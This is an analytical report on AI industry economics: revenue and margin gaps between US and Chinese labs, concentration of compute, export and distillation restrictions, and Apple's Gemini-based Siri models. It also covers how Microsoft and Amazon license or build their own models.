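Suppose two developers each spend $6 billion a year on training and $50 a year on serving each customer. One has 100 million customers and needs $110 a year from each of them to break even. The other has 10 million and needs $650. To match its rival's price and still break even, the smaller developer has to cut its training budget to $600 million. The larger one can then train a better model, win more customers and afford a still better model.

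Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang (张), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese article on Epoch's study, gives annualised revenue of about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, compared with about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly count sales of model access and leave out other AI income, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

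The leaders also keep more of each dollar they earn, so the gap is wider than revenue alone suggests. According to Rhodium Group estimates reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is about 65 per cent, while Zhipu's was about 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore has about 36 times Zhipu's revenue but about 90 times as much left over to pay for research and training.

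Publishing weights makes it even harder to recover the cost. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and began selling access to the model on OpenRouter. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the same model there, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days, even as total use grew. Moonshot has tried to avoid this with Kimi K3, whose licence requires a company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

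Three things weaken the fixed-cost argument:

- **The follower's fixed cost is smaller.** At the rate at which costs are falling, a developer content to arrive six months late needs about half the leader's compute for the same score, before any help from copying or distillation.
- **Investors can pay in place of customers.** Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion, roughly $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. The leaders did the same. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on $4.5 billion of revenue, according to Epoch AI.
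- **Small sellers can grow very fast.** Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August.

The argument therefore applies best to the very front of the field. It implies that few developers will be there, but many could stay a little way behind as long as investors are patient. Signs that it was proving right would be followers running short of new funding while the leaders' prices stayed well above the cost of serving customers, or established labs giving up large training runs.

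### How concentrated is the computing power?

At the end of 2025, Epoch estimates, the five best-resourced developers were using the following amounts of compute, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
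| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some had not yet reached a working data centre. You estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes a quarter of a year, which puts the five developers' share at 38 per cent. If installation takes half a year, 12 million were running and the share is 51 per cent. The share is therefore probably under half, but this is uncertain.

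The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute is probably growing. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending, about fourfold a year, because each new generation of chips provides more computing power for the money. In You's example, two developers hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

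The leaders cannot keep increasing their compute this fast for long. Once they use most of the world's compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up the pace would then require the world to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, and that spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. You expects the leaders' growth to slow, their share to become dominant, or both, within a few years. Judging by Anthropic's expansion, the test case in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a lack of financing is unlikely to stop them before then.

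China is also building AI infrastructure, from a smaller base. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in it in 2026, more than double the year before, compared with about $800 billion for data centres in the United States. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later. 凤凰网 notes that the investment is growing faster than revenue from AI models.

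So far, compute only loosely explains how labs rank in capability. OpenAI had the most compute at the end of 2025 and has held the top score for most of the time since 2023. But Meta was far behind until April 2026 despite its chips, and in August Moonshot, which is not among the five, scored just above Google. If compute were decisive, the capability ranking would increasingly match the compute ranking, and skilled labs with few resources would no longer score near the top.

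### Tighter rules on chips, rentals and accounts

The US government has been making it harder for Chinese developers to get compute. On 16 November 2026 it said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Commerce Department now also limits how data centres elsewhere in Asia rent computing capacity to Chinese companies. Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases as a result, and some of those data centres have idle chips.

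Chinese chips can partly replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has a peak speed of 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. At those speeds, which no real workload reaches, Chinese developers would need about 25 Ascend chips to match one Rubin.

American developers are trying to block distillation. Anthropic checks the identity of some customers more closely, looks for coordinated accounts and shares what it finds with other labs. The security agencies also advise companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers, or to switch them to weaker models without telling them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Bloomberg report of rare collaboration among the American companies on this, and describes it as part of a wider effort by Washington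 to align government and industry.

It is uncertain how well any of this will work. Lambert thinks it is nearly impossible to block distillation completely, because distillers can spread their requests over many accounts and services. He thinks limits on chips would matter far more. He also thinks skills are getting harder to copy. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that the valuable part of training is now the practice environments in which a model learns to do long tasks, which developers never have to show to customers. It also argues that future gains will depend on knowledge from fields such as law and health care that is not on the public web. Lambert expects the gap between open and closed models to grow.

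Tom's Hardware speculates that the restrictions could lengthen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine. Its main current evidence is that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed that index, and on its Progress Index Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in early December.

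If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, the size of the increase will not show which measure worked, because the rental rules and the defences against distillation tightened in the same autumn, but the pattern across companies might. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an end to distillation would hurt independent labs most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. The rental rules should hurt companies that train abroad, such as Alibaba and ByteDance. If Moonshot and MiniMax fall back while Alibaba keeps pace, distillation probably mattered more than sceptics think. If Alibaba falls back but DeepSeek, with its stockpile and its Huawei chips, does not, access to chips was the constraint.

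### Could a lead feed itself?

AI models now do a growing share of the work of building new ones. If the best model speeds up research most, its developer could use it to build the next one sooner, and so turn a small lead into a large one with no further advantage in money or staff. In April 2026, Ho described the gains from using AI this way as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

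Later evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch's figures, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use, measured at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

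The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable results, so it does not show that models are improving twice as fast at vaguer work. It covers one company, and readers cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the evidence could speed up other developers. If that is right, know-how about AI-assisted research can spread between developers as other know-how does.

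How far behind followers fall depends heavily on whether they get the same speed-up from AI assistance as the leader. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch's index and a follower is 7 points, or six months, behind. AI assistance then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year. If the follower stays at 14 points a year, it is nine months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two. If it gets the same speed-up six months after the leader, the lag stays at six months.

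The strongest objection to the idea that a lead reinforces itself is that the leaders sell the tool that gives them the advantage. Any lab that can get an account can use Claude or GPT models for its own research. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal software development. On this view, a leader's private advantage is only the gap between the model its staff use and the one its rivals can buy, and each gap lasts a few months.

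That objection holds as long as the leaders keep selling their best models and followers can afford enough of the assistance. Ho notes that the leaders could keep those models for themselves or for chosen customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Followers also need computing power, because a researcher whose agents run thousands of experiments needs chips for the experiments as well as for the agents. A lab with a tenth of the compute would get the same ideas from the same model but could test far fewer of them.

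The lag does not yet show that the leaders' advantage is compounding. Anthropic's speed-up dates from after October 2025, and over the following year the measured gap between open and closed models stayed roughly flat or narrowed slightly. The effect could take longer to appear, since a model released in late 2026 reflects research from months before. The warning sign would be a lag that grows in months, not just in points, over several successive releases from followers with ample funds and chips.

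## What did Apple license from Google?

A company that falls behind can pay a leading developer for its technology instead of trying to catch up alone. Apple did this in January 2026, when it agreed with Google to base its next AI models on Gemini. The two companies have said little about the agreement, and most of the widely reported details, including the price, come from journalists' unnamed sources.

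### How Apple came to need a supplier

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, and previewed a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant. In one demonstration, Siri used an iPhone user's emails and messages to answer questions about their mother's flight and lunch reservation. Apple later delayed that version, according to MacRumors' *Here's When Apple Plans to Unveil a New Siri* (2026). Observer reports that in June 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, blamed "the limitations of the V1 architecture", saying it could not reach the quality customers expected.

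Apple had its own models, including one that ran on its servers, but they were weak. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (May 2026) independently tested the 2025 server model. The model did noticeably worse than in Apple's published results when given five worked examples before each question. It scored between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025 when asked to reason step by step without examples. With either method, it was further behind the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude models than behind Apple's own figures.

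Apple covered some of the shortfall with a rival's product, ChatGPT. Under an arrangement with OpenAI that dates from 2024, Siri offers to send questions it cannot answer to ChatGPT, and users can tell Siri to ask ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). ChatGPT is also an option in Apple's writing and image tools. It answers these requests under its own name, so the arrangement did not improve Siri itself.

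In 2025 Apple looked for an outside model to put inside Siri. That August, 9to5Mac (2025) reported that Anthropic was Apple's favourite but might be asking too much money, and that Apple had begun testing its own trillion-parameter model. Models with more parameters, or weights, are usually more capable. Duffy, in *Apple teams up with Google Gemini for AI-powered Siri*, cites Bloomberg reporting that Apple also considered OpenAI. The Decoder reports that earlier talks about offering Gemini as a full chatbot had failed. By November, however, Bloomberg was describing a deal with Google as close.

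In December 2025, Apple's AI chief, John Giannandrea, stepped down, and Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, became vice president of AI under Federighi.

### The agreement and its price

Apple and Google confirmed the deal on 12 January 2026 in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Under the multi-year collaboration, the next generation of Apple's models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The companies said Apple had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models. They added that Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests on servers without storing users' data.

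The explanation that Google was the most capable choice may be incomplete. If Anthropic really was the favourite in August, price probably mattered too.

The companies gave no financial terms. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New Siri Will Be Powered By Google Gemini* (2025). That is eight times the 150 billion Bloomberg gave for Apple's own cloud model. The often-repeated total of $5 billion is an estimate by Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management. It would match Bloomberg's figure if the contract ran for five years at a constant price, but neither company has said how long it lasts.

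Apple's reported fee of a billion dollars a year is small beside the cost of competing at the frontier. It would cover about nine days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates how cheap the deal is, because Anthropic's bill presumably includes serving its customers and Apple has other AI costs besides the fee. The fee would be about 2 per cent of the $45.8 billion Apple spent on all research and development in the year to September 2026.

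Apple also pays to run the models. In November its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said that Siri's cloud costs would contribute to lower profit margins in the December quarter, though he attributed most of the drop to memory prices. Apple limits each user's daily use of the server-based features and plans to sell higher limits, according to the German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*.

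The type of contract is uncertain. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a *Financial Times* report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. If so, part of the reported $1 billion may pay for Google's chips rather than its model. A source told Axios that the deal is not exclusive and does not cover search or distribution of the Gemini app (*Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter*). Apple could then buy from other developers, and Google could sell to other platforms.

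### From January to September

Bloomberg expected the personal Siri to arrive in two steps. The first was due in March or early April 2026 in iOS 26.4, an iPhone software update. The second, a full chatbot "competitive with Gemini 3", would follow in iOS 27.

The first step was delayed, and Apple announced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June along with iOS 27. It began releasing Siri AI to the public as an English-language beta in September and added five more languages in October. In November Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, said Siri handled more than 2.5 billion requests a day, but he did not say how many used the new features.

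Siri AI is not available on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, although Europeans have been able to use it on Macs since September. Apple and the European Commission disagree about how much access Apple has to give competing assistants.

Early testers found Siri AI slow and prone to errors, according to Republic World's *Why Apple Left Its Smartest New Feature For Siri Out*. They were using trial versions, and Apple has updated the assistant since.

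### Five models from one foundation

On the day of the June announcement, Apple published a paper on its third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which it describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The family has five members:

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple devices | Everyday text tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
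| AFM 3 Cloud | Not stated | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute | Fast answers to most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not stated | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not stated | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Using tools to complete tasks, complex reasoning |

Apple describes three stages of training. It first pre-trained a common foundation on cloud TPUs, which are AI chips that Google designs and rents out. It then specialised that foundation into the different models and added skills such as understanding images and working with long documents. In post-training, it fine-tuned the models on examples, then used several rounds of reinforcement learning. Finally, Apple compressed each model to run efficiently on its intended chips.

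Four of the five models run on Apple's own chips. Cloud Pro, the most capable, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, and Apple says the privacy guarantees of Private Cloud Compute apply there too. Apple had led people to expect otherwise in January, when Axios reported that Google's models would run on the device or on Apple's own servers.

A program called the System Orchestrator routes each request to a model on the device or in the cloud, based on how hard the request is and how much personal information it needs. For questions about current events, Siri uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service.

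#### How the larger device model works

A language model normally needs all its parameters in a device's working memory, which makes a 20-billion-parameter model impractical on most phones. Core Advanced keeps them in flash storage, where a device also keeps photos and apps. A small part of the model stays in memory, processes the request and selects the relevant groups of parameters. The device loads those groups and combines them with others that every request uses. The model periodically repeats the selection as it generates the answer.

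Apple researchers developed the underlying method, Instruction-Following Pruning, which seems to work well. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured the system on a laptop with Apple's M3 Max chip. Apple's model and its safety models held 2.0 gibibytes of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced used about a third of the energy of the best open version that Simon ran.

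It also finished last of the four models on those 20 problems. That is too few to rank close competitors, but Apple's developer guide also advises against using the device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

#### How good are they?

In side-by-side comparisons, Apple's own graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 per cent of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7 per cent, and presumably judged the rest as ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives the new model about 78 per cent, which is a large improvement for one year.

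The device model, AFM 3 Core, improved less. Graders preferred it on 45.6 per cent of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3 per cent. For questions about images, they preferred AFM 3 Cloud in 37.8 per cent of comparisons and the old server model in 9.6 per cent, so more than half had no winner.

Cloud Pro scored about 10 per cent higher than AFM 3 Cloud for overall satisfaction with its text answers and 14 per cent higher on mathematics. AFM 3 Cloud's satisfaction score was about 36 per cent above the 2025 model's. If both percentages use the same scale, Cloud Pro is about 50 per cent above the 2025 model, and most of that improvement came from AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's chips.

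Apple doesn't compare its models with any rival's, so these results can't show how far it is from the frontier. A model could improve greatly on a weak predecessor and still be well behind. Subramanya told reporters in June that Cloud Pro's quality is "similar to Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, but he did not cite a test that outsiders could repeat.

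Apple promised a technical report "later this summer" with more details, including updated evaluations and benchmarks. It had published the report on its previous generation of models on 17 July 2025, soon after that year's developer conference (Apple, 2025). The 2026 report does not appear to have come out by early December. Apple also had not published a model card for Core Advanced (the page where developers usually describe a new model) by late October, when Simon assembled one from outside measurements.

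### How much of this is Gemini?

The joint statement and Apple's later account are hard to reconcile. In January, the companies said that Apple's models would be based on Gemini. In June, at a talk for reporters after the conference keynote, Federighi said that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none". He said that Apple does not use the models Google deploys to its customers, the systems that deliver those models, the Gemini app's code, or Google Search as the basis for Siri's knowledge. *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) reported much of this the same afternoon.

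Both accounts can be true, because Federighi was ruling out Google's finished products. Apple could still have started from a version of Gemini that Google never sold to anyone else, or used Gemini to help train its own models.

Apple's Subramanya said that Apple trained the four models for its own chips on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, and that it "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is distillation, which Google permitted. The Apple paper doesn't mention Gemini, but it lists synthetic data among the training material, and that data may include those outputs.

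Subramanya's remark fits what The Information had reported in March. According to the passage Gruber (2026) quotes, Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and may use it to make smaller models. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) reports that Apple can train these models on Gemini's reasoning as well as its answers. Ordinary customers rarely get that reasoning, so access to it may be worth more to Apple than the right to run Gemini.

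The Information's report also suggests that Apple runs a copy of Gemini itself, and so holds its weights. Neither company has confirmed this.

The origin of the shared foundation is less clear. The natural reading of Apple's paper is that Apple trained it, since the company writes that it "significantly scaled pre-training" on Google's chips. In that case, "based on Gemini" would mean that Apple used distillation, rented chips and probably received some advice. Alternatively, the foundation may have begun as a Gemini model that Apple trained further.

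The one clue Simon found in the model itself is the size of its vocabulary. A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it. Core Advanced's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, the same number as Gemma 3's, one of Google's open-weight models. A model that starts from another's weights normally keeps the other's tokenizer, so the match is what one would expect if the foundation came from Google. But Apple could also have adopted a Google tokenizer for a model it trained from scratch, perhaps to make distillation easier.

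Cloud Pro is the most likely of the five models to be a modified Gemini. Subramanya's description of distillation covered only the other four. Before launch, reports described a 1.2-trillion-parameter Google model adapted to run on Apple's servers, to be followed by a stronger one that might run on Google's. Republic World, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Siri AI as running on a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, where Apple says Cloud Pro runs. The earlier reports put the model of that size on Apple's servers, so some of the details are probably mixed up. However, Apple says that all five models share one foundation, and if that is literally true, Cloud Pro is no closer to Gemini than the others were at the start.

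### Can users choose Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT inside Siri?

The Siri app in iOS 27 uses Siri by default but lets people switch to ChatGPT at any time, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026). That report is based on the June trial version.

Apple has built a way to add Claude and Gemini but seems not to have enabled it. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported on a planned feature called Extensions, which would let users send Siri's questions to any AI app on their phone whose developer supports it. By May, the plan also included letting users make an outside service the default for Apple's writing and image tools, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026).

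Apple did not mention Extensions in its June keynote, but Mark Gurman of Bloomberg found a working settings panel and an App Store section for them in the trial software, both switched off. In mid-September, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the code was still there, and TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) described the feature as hidden. In November Apple released a trial version of iOS 27.3 that lets all kinds of apps connect to Siri AI but gives other assistants no new access to the phone.

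Republic World gives three reasons for Apple's silence. Apple tells European regulators that giving outside assistants deep access would endanger privacy, and Extensions would weaken that argument. OpenAI was reportedly preparing legal action over limits on ChatGPT's place in Siri, and would lose its exclusive position. Apple also wanted investors to see Siri AI as competitive. These reasons are plausible, but Apple has not explained its decision. Elon Musk's xAI is already suing over the present arrangement, accusing Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to protect their dominance.

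Extensions would be separate from the Google agreement (Shrivastava, 2026, *With iOS 27, Apple may open Siri to Gemini, Claude, more*). A user who chose Gemini would get Google's assistant running on Google's own model, while everyone else would get Siri running on models that Apple made with Google's help. Bloomberg suggests that Extensions could increase Apple's revenue from AI subscriptions bought through its App Store.

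Apple already uses outside models elsewhere in its software. It has built Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into Xcode, its tool for writing apps, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple To Let Users Choose Third-Party AI Models To Power Siri* (2026).

### Does Apple plan to replace Google's technology?

According to The Decoder, Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple intended to return to its own models in the long run and was developing a trillion-parameter model that might be ready for consumer devices in 2026. Apple hoped the model would eventually match Gemini's quality. The Decoder reported that Apple was still building its own models alongside its work on Gemini in spring 2026, partly because Google designs Gemini for chatbots and business customers, which does not always suit Apple's plans for Siri.

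In October 2026 Ternus defended the reliance on Google, telling *TIME* that Apple builds its own technology where it can set itself apart, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*. Mark Quinn, a former Apple employee who now leads AI operations at the company Pearl, told Observer that Apple chose to "license the commoditized technology" and concentrate on the product around it.

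Apple has not said publicly that it will replace Google or set a date for doing so. Its spending does not suggest that it is hurrying to train a frontier model alone. Apple paid $9 billion for property and equipment in the year to September 2026, while Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026. The two figures use different periods and accounting methods, and neither covers AI alone, but those differences can't explain a fifteenfold gap. Apple could rent the computing power instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. It already rents from Google, so replacing Google's models would be easier than replacing Google altogether.

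### Developer, licensee or both?

Apple is a developer in the ordinary sense. It gathers training data, designs its own model architectures and runs reinforcement learning, and its researchers found a way to fit a 20-billion-parameter model on a phone. A company that only resold Gemini would do none of this. Quinn describes Apple as a buyer of commodity technology, which leaves out most of the work that went into the device models.

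Apple is also a licensee. It pays Google, trains on Gemini's outputs and runs its best model in Google's data centres. The agreement lets Apple build its own models from another developer's, which makes it a licensee even if, as the *Financial Times* reports, the contract is for cloud computing. Apple's 2024 arrangement with OpenAI gave it much less. Siri can pass a question to ChatGPT, but no publicly known term lets Apple train on the answers.

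If the agreement with Google ended, the models on people's phones would presumably keep working, unless the contract takes away Apple's right to use them. Apple would have to host Cloud Pro elsewhere, and might have to give it up if it is a modified Gemini. Apple would also lose the teacher model for its next generation, and would have to buy the right to train on another developer's outputs or train without a teacher. The best evidence of how well it does without one is its 2025 models, which were well behind.

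Apple therefore developed Core Advanced with help, while Google may have developed much of Cloud Pro. Apple should be counted among companies that train their own models, but not yet among frontier developers, because no independent test places Cloud Pro near the frontier. Even a good score would not show how much of the model Google developed.

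## What do other platforms license, and what do they build themselves?

Apple's agreement with Google reportedly lets Apple train its own models on Gemini's answers and reasoning. Few platforms get that much from a supplier. Most either pay for answers from a model the supplier runs or put the supplier's app on their devices. Some also own part of the supplier.

### Six kinds of arrangement

The simplest arrangement is pay-per-use, in which the platform sends each request to the supplier's model and pays for the amount of text that goes in and out. Microsoft appears to use Anthropic's Claude models this way in Copilot, its assistant for office software. The platform doesn't need a copy of the model's weights, and it can switch suppliers by sending its requests elsewhere.

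A supplier may also adapt a model for one platform. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon agreed to develop customised models for the applications that Amazon's customers use, and Amazon's teams can tailor those models further, according to OpenAI (2026). A customised model is harder to replace than a standard one because the platform would have to repeat the tuning with a new supplier.

Some contracts let the customer build new models from the supplier's. Amazon sells this right through a service called Nova Forge. Customers add their data early in the training of Nova, Amazon's own family of models, instead of at the end, to create their own variant (Amazon, 2025). Early customers included Booking.com, Reddit and Sony (Axios, *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips*, 2025). The service costs $100,000 a year, and the finished models run only on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models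 (Harvey, *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025*, 2025). Apple's terms look much freer, since the models it refined with Gemini's outputs run on its own phones.

A platform can instead offer several assistants and let the user choose, as Samsung does on its Galaxy phones with Gemini and Perplexity. Each assistant keeps its own name, so the arrangement is closer to distributing another company's product than to licensing a model.

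In some deals the developer pays the platform. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice-president, testified in April 2025, in the American antitrust case over Google's search engine, that Google had been paying Samsung since January of that year to preinstall the Gemini app. Samsung received a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of Gemini's advertising revenue. (Later in 2025 the court barred Google from making deals of this kind exclusive.)

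Other deals also involve investment or cloud spending. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The price Amazon pays for Claude is therefore only one part of a larger deal, and neither company has much reason to set it as unrelated companies would.

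### Microsoft: from one supplier to a mix

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Copilot at first ran only on OpenAI's models. By summer 2025, customers were complaining that it was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, an idea he remembers as "heresy" at the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays this account from The Information. Copilot now has a router that sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

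Microsoft presented seven of its own MAI models at its 2026 developer conference, for reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription. In July, Bloomberg reported that MAI models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, a tiny share of the total.

Cost is a large part of why Microsoft is starting to replace OpenAI and Anthropic models with its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in June that Microsoft pays Anthropic a lot of money and that "our goal is to reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". OpenAI's technology is cheaper for Microsoft because of their long partnership, but Microsoft is preparing in case it has to pay market rates later, according to The Tech Portal's *Microsoft begins replacing OpenAI, Anthropic models with in-house MAI AI* (2026).

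MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, was far behind OpenAI and Anthropic and about level with DeepSeek V3.2 on the benchmarks available at launch, according to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*. Microsoft said that human evaluators found MAI-Thinking-1 as good at coding as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in a post on 23 July that Microsoft does not need its own model to be the best at everything. The company trains its MAI models with reinforcement learning inside particular products, on the work customers do there, and moves traffic to them where they match the frontier models. The hardest tasks still go to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nadella also described keeping a product's memory, context and tools separate from the model, so that Microsoft can swap models without breaking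 the product (ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Expands In-House MAI Models For Everyday Tasks* (2026)).

The argument is plausible because Kimi K3 matched the leading models on some programming tasks while months behind in mathematics, and editing a spreadsheet is a narrower job than programming. But the evidence that MAI matches frontier models in Excel comes from Microsoft, which saves money whenever it judges the cheaper model good enough. Customers might pay the same and get a weaker model, as The Decoder warns, or pay extra to keep Claude or GPT.

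### Amazon: customer, shareholder and rival

Amazon announced Alexa+, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant, in February 2025. It runs on language models "from both Amazon Nova and Anthropic" (Amazon, 2026). Amazon last edited that page on 1 September 2026, but only to correct the subscription details. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* named the same two suppliers in October. OpenAI may become a third. Early in 2026 it was reportedly in talks with Amazon about improving Alexa, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members*. The February agreement with OpenAI covers Amazon's customer-facing applications but does not name Alexa.

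That agreement is also the largest example of a model deal tied to other business. Amazon is to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at the start and $35 billion when "certain conditions are met". OpenAI is to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion commitment, and to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI of their own, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. They are also shareholders. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Amazon owned 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The shares carry no votes. Amazon's stake was worth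 about $160 billion at the listing price of $83. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent if it converted all of them.

#### From Nova to Ergo

Amazon has always wanted its own models alongside Anthropic's. When it introduced Nova in December 2024, it said customers wanted things Anthropic did not offer, such as video, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, stressed the cost of computing (Fortune, 2024). Nova did not become as popular as the leading models. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said its models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap in a year (Stan, 2026).

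Within weeks, Amazon was reportedly retiring most of its Nova models, including the high-end Premier. The company moved resources to a research group under Pieter Abbeel, who was to deliver one new flagship model by the end of the year (The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*). Existing customers could still use the old models, but Amazon stopped developing them, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*.

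The new model, Ergo, was released on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and anyone can download its weights. Ron Diamant, a vice-president in Amazon's chip business, said that no American company of Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model, "So we decided to plug that hole" (Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026)). By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release.

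How close Ergo looks depends on the task. The table gives pass rates in per cent from Amazon's (2026) launch post. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon are private tests that Amazon built from internal work it kept out of training.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Muse Spark Open | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 56.6 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| AI SWE (private, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 28.1 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
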